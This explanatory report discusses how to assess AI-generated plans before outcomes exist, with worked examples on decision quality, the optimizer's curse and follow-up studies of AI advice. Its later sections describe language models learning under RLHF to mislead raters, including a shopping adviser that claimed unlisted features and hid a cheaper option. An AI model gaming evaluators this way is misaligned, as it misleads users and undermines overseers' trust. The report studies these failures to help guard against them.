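# Assessing AI-produced plans and recommendations before their outcomes are known

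## What it means to judge a plan before its results are in

An advance judgement is an assessment of a plan before its results exist. Managers, grant panels and ministers have always had to make them, but AI has changed the supply of plans. A language model can write a business strategy, a research proposal or a policy recommendation in minutes. Evidence of whether the plan was any good may take months or years to arrive and may be hard to interpret, and somebody has to accept or reject the plan in the meantime. Below, the planner is the AI system that produces the plan, the reviewer is the person or model that judges it and decides whether to accept it, and the outcome is what happens after people carry out the plan, measured against its goal.

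This example, which is invented, is used throughout. A chain of 20 clinics wastes 18% of its appointment slots because patients miss their visits. The planner, an AI agent, recommends overbooking software, which books more patients than there are slots because some will probably not come. The software costs $400,000. The planner forecasts that it will cut waste to 10% within 12 months and estimates that, if it works, the gain will be $900,000 before subtracting the price. The chain must decide now whether to buy it.

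### Why a plan is harder to check than code or a fact

If the chain had asked the same agent for a program to count missed visits, it could easily have checked the program's count against last month's records. If it had asked how many visits patients missed in March, someone could have looked up the answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say how. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement is systematically wrong, as it may be for many plans.

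Slow feedback makes a plan even harder to judge. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores work tasks from 1 to 10 on several dimensions to rate how well AI could learn them through trial and reward. One scale runs from contested judgement by rare experts up to a fully automatic check. Another runs from feedback that is rare, delayed and impossible to break into parts up to immediate feedback at every step. The overbooking plan would score low on the second scale because its result comes only once, after a year, as a single percentage.

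Both difficulties arise because the usefulness of advice depends on what happens after someone acts on it, not on the text itself. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about advice in general. For the clinics, usefulness depends on at least three things that nobody can learn from reading the advice.

A plan's results depend partly on future events and on how well people carry it out. A bad flu winter could empty the waiting rooms or fill them. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, from SDG, a consulting firm that specialises in large corporate decisions, points out that poor implementation can undermine a good decision. For example, receptionists who dislike telling patients to wait may quietly stop double-booking.

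The third is what would have happened without the plan. Walls (2016), in *What's a Good Decision?*, observes that managers usually cannot see what a rejected option would have brought. Suppose waste does fall to 10%, but the chain also started sending text reminders that spring, and the reminders alone would have brought it down to 12%. The software then accounts for only 2 of the 8 percentage points. At the planner's valuation, those 2 points are worth $225,000, so the plan would have met its target but lost money.

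### What a reviewer can assess today

A reviewer can still do a good deal before the results are in, provided they don't combine three different assessments into one overall impression.

A plan is internally sound if its parts fit each other. Some of the checks are arithmetic. Cutting waste from 18% to 10% recovers 8 slots in every 100, so a gain of $900,000 implies that the chain's slots are worth $11.25 million in total over the same period. If another page of the plan puts appointment income at $5 million, the plan contradicts itself, and a reviewer can see that without knowing anything about clinics. Other checks are logical, such as whether the plan provides for days when everybody turns up.

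Present-day premises are claims about how things stand now, such as that waste is 18% or that $400,000 covers all 20 sites. The 18% might include visits that patients cancelled early enough for someone else to take the slot. Such premises can be checked today, though this may take some digging, and the planner may never have stated them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studies ways to make people stop and think about an AI's plan for a writing task, notes that AI-generated plans in programming and data analysis also encode assumptions about what data exist, what order to work in and what constraints apply. It adds that a reviewer of open-ended work often has to assess how the AI framed the task, as well as look for factual and logical errors. For example, the clinics' real problem may be that patients wait six weeks for an appointment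 and give up, in which case the plan could be misdirected even if every number in it is right.

The third assessment concerns the forecast that the plan will work. A reviewer can't verify this forecast by inspecting the document and can at best assign it a probability. The other two assessments inform that probability, but they can't establish that the plan will succeed. A false premise can be enough to make it fail, while even with true premises and correct arithmetic, its success still depends on how patients and staff behave next year.

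Reviewers can't yet measure a plan's outcome, so they tend to use a proxy, something they can measure now instead, such as a panel's rating or a rubric score. Proxies are unavoidable, but they can mislead, as researchers have found by carrying out AI plans. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for plan-writing agents built on 150 synthetic scenarios, warns that its metrics may not match expert judgement and that readers should not treat them as measures of correctness in a real domain or of operational usefulness.

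### Good decisions and good outcomes

A plan can deserve acceptance and then fail. Decision analysis rests on this distinction between a good decision and a good outcome. Parnell and Bresnick (2013), in *Introduction to Decision Analysis*, define a good decision as one that is logically consistent with the decision-maker's preferences, alternatives and assessment of the uncertainties. A good outcome is an event that the decision-maker likes. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the difference with poker. A player who always makes the play with the best chance of winning, even if that chance is only 51%, is playing correctly and will still lose about 49 such hands in 100. Calling one of those losses a bad decision is outcome bias, which means judging a choice by how it turned out instead of by what the player knew at the time.

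McCombs School of Business' *Strategic Decision Making* argues that an outcome may take many years to unfold, and people who must decide today cannot wait until it is complete to make a judgement. But the elements of a good decision can be checked when the decision is made. Walls lists these as information, alternatives, values and logic. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* adds a helpful frame and a commitment to follow through, making six, and holds that a decision is only as good as its weakest element.

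Parnell and Bresnick's definition poses a problem for anyone reviewing an AI's plan. A decision that follows logically from a wildly optimistic forecast can still count as good, because the test is consistency with the decision-maker's own assessment. That is tolerable when the decision-maker formed the assessment carefully, but in the clinic case the planner supplied it. A clinic chain that accepts the planner's 10% figure and reasons flawlessly from it has checked very little. The National Academies' guide partly fixes this by also requiring factual competence, meaning that the beliefs behind a decision should reflect how the world works.

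Good decisions should also produce more good outcomes over the long run, but the literature offers less support for this claim than its confident tone suggests. Parnell and Bresnick state it as a belief, and the Decision Education Foundation asserts it. The two sources are also connected, since Howard was the foundation's first president and helped found SDG. The claim is plausible, but confirming it for a particular way of reviewing plans would eventually require counting outcomes.

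### False acceptance and false rejection

We can count a reviewer's mistakes using a cruder definition of quality, in which a plan is good if it would reach its goal when carried out and bad if it would not. Luck makes this definition less reliable for any single plan, but the proportions of good and bad plans are still informative over many. A false acceptance is a bad plan that the reviewer accepts, and a false rejection is a good plan that the reviewer rejects. People may discover a false acceptance if they measure the results, but they almost never discover a false rejection, because nobody carries out the plan. An overcautious reviewer can therefore go years without a recorded mistake.

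Suppose that 30% of plans like the clinics' are good. A reviewer would normally estimate this from the base rate, the share of comparable past plans that succeeded. Suppose also that a check passes 90% of the good plans and 60% of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans:

| | Pass the check | Fail the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Bad plans | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| All plans | 69 | 31 | 100 |

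The probability that a plan is good, given that it passed, is

P(good | pass) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42) ≈ 0.39.

So a plan that passes is good about 39% of the time, compared with 30% before the check. Most people would probably assume a much higher figure if they heard that the check passes nearly all good plans. Failing is more informative, since only 3 of the 31 plans that fail are good, or about 10%.

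A 39% chance of success is too low to justify buying the software if a failed rollout recovers nothing. The chain would be paying $400,000 for a chance at $900,000, so it breaks even when that chance is 400/900, or about 44%. At 39%, it should expect to lose about $48,000. A check that passed every good plan would raise the chance only to 42%. Halving the share of bad plans that pass, from 60% to 30%, would raise it to 56% and make the purchase worthwhile. When most plans are bad, a reviewer usually gains more by rejecting more of them than by approving the last few good ones.

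### How a planner may learn to please its reviewer

The share of bad plans that get through a check depends on the planner as well as the check, and in particular on how the planner learned to write plans.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements, and then adjust the first model so that it earns high scores from the second. The judgements often take the form of choices between two answers. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as their main case, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

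P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that best fit the choices people made. Human choices of this kind remain in use: Anthropic, in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, lists "preference selection" among the tasks for which it engages crowd workers.

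The procedure doesn't use outcomes. If raters lean towards answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the next stage of training makes the planner more likely to agree. Shapira and colleagues proved that, under light training pressure, a model will endorse users' false beliefs more often if endorsing answers receive more reward on average than correcting ones. With code, a unit test (an automatic check that a program returns the right result) can supply the reward instead of a rater. A 12-month forecast about missed appointments has no such test, and a manager who already likes the idea of overbooking may rate a plan highly because it recommends overbooking.

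The effect on false acceptance can be large. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, could measure it because they used tasks with known answers. In one experiment, people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. They approved 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it, although the model had hardly improved at the task. These numbers may not carry over to business plans, because the task was different and the model was small by today's standards. But if we replace the 60% in the clinic calculation with these two rates, the chance that a passing plan is good drops from 48%, which is above the break-even point, to 37%, which is below it. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure to leave mostly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

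### The kinds of check

Reviewers can reduce false acceptances in several ways. In a pre-mortem, people assume that the plan has already failed and write down the reasons. In adversarial critique, a critic, either a person or a model, looks for faults, and in a debate two models argue opposite sides before a judge. To check assumptions, reviewers identify the cruxes, the uncertain questions whose answers could change the recommendation, and weigh the value of answering them. They can also compare the plan with its alternatives, including doing nothing, and with the record of similar plans. Predictors trained on past cases can estimate how a new plan will turn out. In a staged trial, the chain would install the software at two or three clinics first and pay for the rest only if missed slots there began to fall.

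## What happened when AI plans and advice were carried out

Few researchers have followed AI proposals through to their outcomes, because each one takes someone weeks or months to carry out. Two studies have done so with enough cases to compare groups. In one, experts carried out research ideas and other experts reviewed the results. In the other, small business owners in Kenya received AI advice and later reported their revenue and profits. Both studies assigned the ideas or advice at random, so the results don't depend on who was already keen on AI.

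### Research ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether AI-generated research ideas would still score higher than human ones after both were carried out. The ideas came from an earlier experiment in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. In that experiment, experts scored ideas without knowing which came from human researchers and which from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the AI ideas scored higher.

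They recruited 43 researchers, each of whom named some preferred topics and then received a random idea from among them. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea, and nobody knew the source. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. They could adjust the experiments but not the method that the idea proposed. Another 58 experts, who didn't know the source either, then wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project. These are the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10:

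| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

Effectiveness is the most important score here because reviewers predicted how well each method would work before execution and judged its measured results afterwards. On the later review form, a 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods in some tests, a 5 means mixed results, and a 3 means the method mostly just matches existing ones. Reviewers therefore expected real improvement from the AI ideas, but after execution rated them somewhere between mixed and mostly ineffective. The human ideas performed about as well as reviewers had expected.

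The extra fall for AI ideas is statistically significant on all four measures. For effectiveness, the p-value is 0.003, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the true fall were the same for both groups.

The human lead at the end is much less certain. If each idea counts as one data point, none of the final differences is significant (p is 0.27 for effectiveness). When Si and colleagues also counted all 181 reviews as separate data points, the human ideas were significantly ahead on everything but novelty. But reviews of the same paper aren't independent, since four people who read about the same failed experiment will probably all mark it down. It is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead, and that nobody yet knows whether they ended up behind. Neither group did well by the standards of the field, where an overall score of 4 on the review form means rejection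 from a major conference.

The early scores barely predicted which ideas would later do well, which matters more than these averages to someone choosing among individual plans. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between early and late scores (1 if they lined up perfectly, 0 if they were unrelated) was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 for the overall score and −0.32 for excitement. Among the human ideas, the correlations were 0.02, 0.16 and 0.21, respectively.

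These estimates are imprecise because they are based on so few ideas. With 24 ideas, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Early scores could therefore be moderately useful, though even a correlation of 0.54 would leave about 70% of the variation in results unexplained. The estimate of −0.32 is also too imprecise to show that exciting AI ideas do worse.

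### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject to see what had changed. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and then judged how good that would be. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", and added that it would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded. The clinics' managers would be doing the same if they rated the overbooking plan by how welcome a fall in waste to 10% would be.

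After the projects were carried out, the reviews of almost every one discussed measured performance. One reviewer marked down an AI idea for making a chatbot more empathetic because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also began to complain about missing comparisons with stronger methods, unusual metrics, heavy use of computing power and results that might not generalise, all of which the early reviews had almost entirely overlooked. Some of these complaints depended on results, but others could probably have been made earlier, since a careful reader can often estimate from a method's description how much computing power it needs.

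The executors' changes suggest the same thing. They made an average of 2.9 changes per human idea and 3.1 per AI idea, all to details of the experiments. But several changes exposed false premises of a kind that a reviewer can check before a plan is carried out. One AI idea called for a test on a dataset that does not exist. Another relied on two datasets that lacked the speaker information its experiment needed. A reviewer might have found both problems with about an hour of searching.

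The AI ideas were also harder to carry out within a budget. Six of them proposed paying people to evaluate the results, and the executors used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. No human idea needed that change. One AI idea earned its early score partly for a planned study with native speakers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The executor dropped the native speakers because the project couldn't afford them, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for having no manual evaluation.

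Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found another sign that the text of an idea is a poor guide to how well evidence supports it. They compared 26 pairs of ideas, each pairing a version that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge reading only the final text preferred the untested version in ten pairs, and being able to look up other sources did not prevent this. Some of those preferences may have been right, since an untested rewrite can be the better idea, but the judge did not reliably give ideas credit for having been tested.

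### Other explanations for the fall

Replacing human evaluators explains very little of the result. When Si and colleagues excluded the six affected ideas, the remaining AI ideas fell by 1.92 points on effectiveness, compared with 1.88 for the full set.

A more serious possibility is that the people working on AI ideas executed them less carefully, which would have hurt their results regardless of the ideas' quality. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and identically for code quality. However, people spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and only 94 on each AI idea. Spending less time might have hurt the results, or people might have had less to do because a method clearly wasn't working. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

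The later reviewers may also have been stricter. They were a new group and were judging finished papers instead of proposals. The overall score of the human ideas fell by 0.63, which fits this explanation. But stricter marking should have lowered the scores of both the AI and human ideas, and the human ideas' scores hardly changed on the other three measures.

Regression to the mean could also explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. An unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, because the luck that raised it seldom repeats. The AI ideas started with higher scores, so luck may have raised them more. If their early lead of 1.17 points on effectiveness was entirely luck, they would be expected to fall 1.17 points further than the human ideas. They fell 1.83 points further, and the remaining 0.66 points is the human ideas' final lead, which could be chance.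 The figures are therefore consistent with the AI ideas' early lead having been entirely luck.

Chance is unlikely to explain the AI ideas' early lead. Luck tends to average out over 24 ideas, and the early difference was highly significant (p = 0.001). The researchers also drew the ideas at random; picking the top scorers would have made a later drop in scores more likely. It's more plausible that the early reviewers systematically overrated the AI ideas, but that would be the study's own finding rather than an alternative to it.

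The sample is small, so one unusually good or bad executor could shift a group's average. Comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation between ideas, which is why 43 projects were enough to show that the groups' scores fell by different amounts, but too few to rank the groups by final score. Another 23 recruits dropped out, all but one for personal reasons. If some of them actually quit because their ideas were hopeless, the finished projects make the ideas look better than they were.

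The sample is also narrow, because all the ideas were about prompting, meaning how to phrase and organise instructions to a language model. The later scores are still opinions about a four-page paper. They are a better proxy than the early scores because they are based on experiments, but they do not measure whether the research turned out to matter.

### An AI adviser for businesses in Kenya

For a business like the clinic chain, the closer comparison is a field experiment by Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as farms, food stalls, clothes shops and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had run the business for a year.

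A random half of the owners got free use, through WhatsApp, of an adviser built on OpenAI's model GPT-4. It answered most business questions with three to five suggestions, and owners could ask for more detail. Otis and colleagues warned these owners that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and told them to think carefully about what to follow. The other half got links to standard business guides, which served as a placebo because people rarely read such guides. Only one owner in the study mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business.

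The outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profits. Owners reported these figures in three surveys before the adviser became available and in four more over the following two months.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. In the 2024 working paper, the estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. That interval allows for a modest gain but rules out one of about 0.40, the largest found in earlier experiments in which workers used AI for well-defined tasks.

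The average combined different results for stronger and weaker businesses. As planned in advance, the researchers divided the owners by whether their businesses had been doing better or worse than the median before the experiment. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made the weaker half nearly 10% worse off, while the stronger half may have gained over 15%. After a correction for the number of tests, the evidence for the gain (p = 0.09) is weaker than for the loss (p = 0.02). The difference between the two halves is significant (p = 0.02).

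Regression to the mean can't explain this split, because the researchers compared each half with its own placebo group. Businesses having a bad spell when the study began would tend to recover, but those in the placebo group would recover just as much.

### Similar advice, different choices

There is no evidence in the logs that the stronger owners got better advice by asking better questions. Among owners who used the adviser, the median number of messages sent was nine in the weaker half and eight in the stronger half, and the median number of suggestions was 15 in both. Otis and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the adviser's answers which half an owner belonged to. It was right 48% of the time, no better than always guessing the larger group. This test could miss a small difference in quality, but probably not a large one.

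The owners differed in what they did next. In the surveys, 41% of weaker owners in the placebo group mentioned discounts or advertising among their recent changes, and access to the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. It had no such effect on the stronger owners, who were more likely to credit the AI and to describe changes particular to their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of an internet café owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash owner who introduced a popular detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

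Two conversations that Otis and colleagues published in full show what this filtering can look like. A fast-food stall owner from the stronger half asked how to stand out from the competition. The adviser suggested unusual dishes, a loyalty scheme and community events. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and push prices beyond what customers could pay, and that community events might cost too much. The adviser then offered cheaper versions, and later suggested trying new dishes gradually.

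A milk seller from the weaker half asked what else to stock and picked other dairy products from the adviser's list. The adviser recommended starting with a small quantity. The seller later reported that there was no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products, and then that yoghurt had failed. The adviser's next list began with making cheese. Two conversations can't establish a pattern among hundreds of owners, but in the first one the owner was plainly reviewing the advice.

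The evidence for the researchers' explanation is weaker than the evidence for the split between stronger and weaker owners. They didn't plan this part of the analysis in advance or randomise which suggestions the owners followed. Their explanation has also changed since a February 2024 draft, in which Otis and colleagues attributed the weaker owners' losses to asking for help with harder tasks. Their later analysis of the questions did not support that account.

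Discounts and advertising aren't bad in themselves. In the placebo group, the stronger owners mentioned them more often than the weaker ones (55% against 41%). For the explanation to work, these tactics must have been wrong for the particular businesses that used them, or the owners must have carried them out badly. The study measured neither. Two months is also a short time to judge advertising, which costs money before it brings in customers.

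### Why the user's choice is part of a plan's quality

If the explanation is even roughly right, nobody can give a list of suggestions a single quality score that holds for all users. The expected value of a list to a particular user is

value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …,

where p is the chance that the user carries out a suggestion and v is what it would do for that user's business. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a list contains two suggestions. Renting out gaming accessories would raise profit by 15%, and cutting prices would lower it by 10%. An owner with an 80% chance of taking the good suggestion and a 20% chance of taking the bad one can expect to gain 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10%. An owner with the opposite habits can expect to lose 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 10 = −5%, a loss of 5%. A reviewer who graded only the text would give both owners' lists the same mark.

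The formula also shows that when a reviewer removes bad suggestions, the people who are worst at spotting them benefit most. If the reviewer removes the price cut from the list and the second owner does nothing in its place, that owner's expected loss of 5% becomes a gain of 3%, an improvement of 8 percentage points. The first owner's expected result improves by only 2 points.

Even a plan with one recommendation leaves choices open. If the clinic chain buys the overbooking software, someone still has to decide how many patients to double-book and at which sites. A cautious manager and a reckless one would get different results from the same plan, so a reviewer needs to know who will carry it out and which parts they are likely to keep.

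The study of research ideas removed most of this choice. The people carrying out the ideas had to stay with the proposed method even when it was going badly, whereas a researcher working freely might have dropped it after a week. The later scores therefore reflect unfiltered ideas, a harsher test than most AI ideas would face in practice. The weaker half of the Kenyan owners still lost money on average, even though they could ignore any of the advice.

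In their article for managers, the researchers suggest remedies such as decision checklists and warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins. Their experiment didn't test these. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice well.

### What newer evidence changes

Both studies used models that are now old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Their results don't show how often a current model's plans fail, and they probably understate what current models can do.

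AI can now carry out some plans too. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models proposed ways to improve the training of language models, and other models wrote the code and ran the experiments. When GPT-5 did this work, 42% to 78% of the ideas ran to completion, depending on the task and the model that proposed them. The best of 50 ideas from one freely downloadable model beat the existing method on both tasks.

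That removes much of the problem in fields where a computer can score the result, because nobody needs to guess which idea is best if they can try all 50. But the best of 50 ideas reveals little about the typical one, and the clinic chain can't try 50 plans for the same year. The experiment's results also depended heavily on which model executed the ideas. On one task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran to completion when the same model executed them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 executed them.

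Other recent work suggests that ideas are still a weak point for AI. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated economics research with human research and found a larger gap in the quality of the ideas (2.23 standard deviations) than in their execution (0.90). In *IdeaTaste* (November 2026), reviewers compared AI research proposals with papers from the same year. The proposals scored 4 points lower on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success.

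These results look like a reversal of the earlier experiment, in which reviewers rated the AI ideas above the human ones before anyone carried them out, but the two comparisons differ. *IdeaTaste* compared its proposals with papers whose ideas had already worked. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the papers, so suspicion about the source may have lowered the proposals' scores. Reviewers may also have become more sceptical of AI ideas, and if so, the scores of those ideas may now drop less once they are carried out.

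None of these three newer studies scored the same ideas before and after people carried them out, so they don't show whether early scores have become better at predicting results. They also don't bear on the Kenyan result, which depends on the users as well as the model. Only about a third of those owners used ChatGPT weekly in 2023. People with more practice might choose better, although the researchers found no sign that regular users fared differently. A stronger model could make fewer bad suggestions or ask more about the business before making any. Another trial would be needed to show whether that would turn the weaker owners' loss into a gain.

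## Why approval on the spot favours plausible plans

A plan can earn a high score because it is good or because the reviewer overrates it, so choosing the top-scoring plan tends to favour overrated plans as well as good ones. Training a planner to earn high scores can make this worse, because the planner can learn to produce plans that reviewers overrate.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose the clinic chain asks its planner for 20 plans to reduce missed appointments, scores them all and takes the winner. Let v be a plan's true value and e the reviewer's error, so that the score is

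s = v + e.

Assume that v and e are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions centred on zero, and that the average plan breaks even. Choose units in which v has a variance of 1, and let σ² be the variance of e. The best estimate of a plan's value, given its score, is then

E[v | s] = s / (1 + σ²).

If σ² = 1, the errors vary as much as the plans do, and the reviewer should halve every score. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 1.87 × √2 ≈ 2.64, and the winner's true value averages half that, 1.32. If one unit is worth $100,000, the chain thinks it has found a gain of $264,000 but should expect $132,000.

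Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. Taking the top plan is still sensible, since it beats a random pick by 1.32 units on average, but its score overstates its value. If the chain's managers could earn $200,000 by spending the year on something else, believing the score would lead them to give that up for a plan worth $132,000.

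The size of the problem depends on how noisy the scores are and how many plans compete:

| Plans | Error variance σ² | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 2.09 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 4 | 4.18 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

A less accurate reviewer chooses a worse plan and gives it a higher score. Asking for 100 plans instead of 20, which costs almost nothing with AI, finds a better plan, but only half of the increase in score is an increase in true value. Assuming σ² = 1 may also overstate the reviewer's accuracy, since it implies a correlation of 0.71 between score and true value. If the correlation were 0.17, the imprecise estimate for the effectiveness of AI research ideas, the best of 20 plans would have a true value of only 0.32.

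Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, but scores for plans that are harder to judge should be reduced more. Suppose a familiar plan to send text reminders scores 2, with an error variance of 0.5, and an unusual plan to redesign the booking system scores 3, with an error variance of 4. The estimates are 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33 for the reminders and 3/5 = 0.6 for the redesign. A reviewer who compares raw scores will choose the redesign, although the reminders are probably worth more than twice as much.

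Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, as the formula above does. To estimate σ², however, the chain needs both the scores and the outcomes of past plans. Without them, it can at least take into account how many candidates the winner beat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) do this for their own results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, warning that the score of their best AI-designed method is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

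### When the planner learns from the scores

The errors discussed so far have been due to chance. Under RLHF, they may no longer average zero, because the planner can learn to produce whatever reviewers overrate, such as confident forecasts. A discount based on older plans would then be too small. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines aim at it.

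Liang and colleagues argue that the weak point is the evaluator's forecast. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict what will come of it, and the advice itself influences the prediction. They distinguish two ways to value the same piece of advice:

foresight value = E[U(x)], with x drawn from b(x | z)

hindsight value = E[U(x)], with x drawn from P(x | w)

Here x is the state of the world after the conversation, and U(x) is the benefit the user can expect from that state. In the foresight value, b is what the user believes about the world, given their state of mind z after hearing the advice. In the hindsight value, P is the estimate a separate world model (a system that predicts consequences) makes from its own information w. An adviser can change z just by talking, so it can raise the foresight value without making anyone better off.

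### A shopping adviser that learned to mislead

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. A customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The adviser, a small language model, can see a table of each product's price and eight features. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. The customer's utility is

- 0 for buying nothing
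- −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one.

If two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 1,438/1,860 ≈ 0.77.

A larger language model played the customers and supplied the ratings for training. During ordinary RLHF, satisfaction ratings rose while utility fell. One adviser finished with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Because only unsuitable purchases have negative utility, at least 71% of its customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. In one conversation, an adviser recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the table didn't give that set's resolution.

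The adviser with the average utility of −0.71 learned online, by repeatedly writing new answers and receiving scores for them. Another version learned offline from a fixed set of comparisons and had a utility of −0.51. The difference fits the idea that more chances to search for pleasing answers do more harm, though the two training methods also differ in other ways. Ratings also rose while utility fell for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

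The proposed remedy is hindsight simulation. The customer talks to the adviser and makes a choice as before, and the world model then simulates what happens next, such as the television turning out not to have 8K resolution. The evaluator rates the adviser only after seeing this. Online training on these later ratings produced an average utility of 0.18. The average rating was only 0.41, perhaps because the adviser no longer told customers that every product suited them.

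The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with an adviser trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the adviser, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep the product.

| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
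| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers received similar first ratings. For the adviser trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no detectable relationship with utility (p = 0.47), but for the other adviser it was clearly related to utility (p = 0.0005). So a planner's training can affect how informative a reviewer's score is, even if the reviewer judges plans in the same way.

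Hindsight is easy to apply in the shop example, because whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled when the customer asks. To judge the overbooking plan this way, the simulator would have to predict how patients and receptionists will behave next year. Liang and colleagues did not test such forecasts.

### Why the simulator must not read the advice

If the simulator were given the adviser's claim that the $1,010 television had 8K resolution, it might simulate a happy customer, and the adviser would earn a reward for the false claim. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the simulator's instructions, so the adviser can affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the customer does.

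This is harder with a plan, because a plan contains actions as well as forecasts. The input to the clinics' simulator must include the chain's plan to double-book Monday mornings, but it should leave out the forecast that waste will fall to 10%. Someone would have to separate the two, and some sentences mix them. "Double-book the patients who are unlikely to come" is an instruction, but it also assumes that the software can identify those patients.

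The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to help. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the adviser's own, much smaller model, the simulated outcomes were less accurate, but utility still reached 0.12, compared with −0.71 under RLHF. They explain that the adviser has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, because what the adviser says can't affect them.

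That protects against persuasion but not against consistent errors in the simulator. If the simulator underestimates how many patients will leave after a long wait, training will favour overbooking even if the planner describes it honestly. This is the optimizer's curse again, but the errors now come from the simulator.

A simulation can also be too short. Liang and colleagues prove that when each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, stopping after step N causes an error of at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference between two ways of acting. If each step is a month and γ is 0.9, the error could be up to 25% of that difference when the simulation stops after month 12, and about 7% after month 24. A one-year simulation could therefore miss much of the harm if overbooking slowly drives patients to other clinics.

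Seeing how the chosen option turned out doesn't show the customer whether there was a better one. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $770 and one at $950. An adviser trained with hindsight simulation said only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it and it did have the racks, so the simulated outcome didn't reveal the $770 model. A planner could hide a cheaper alternative in the same way.

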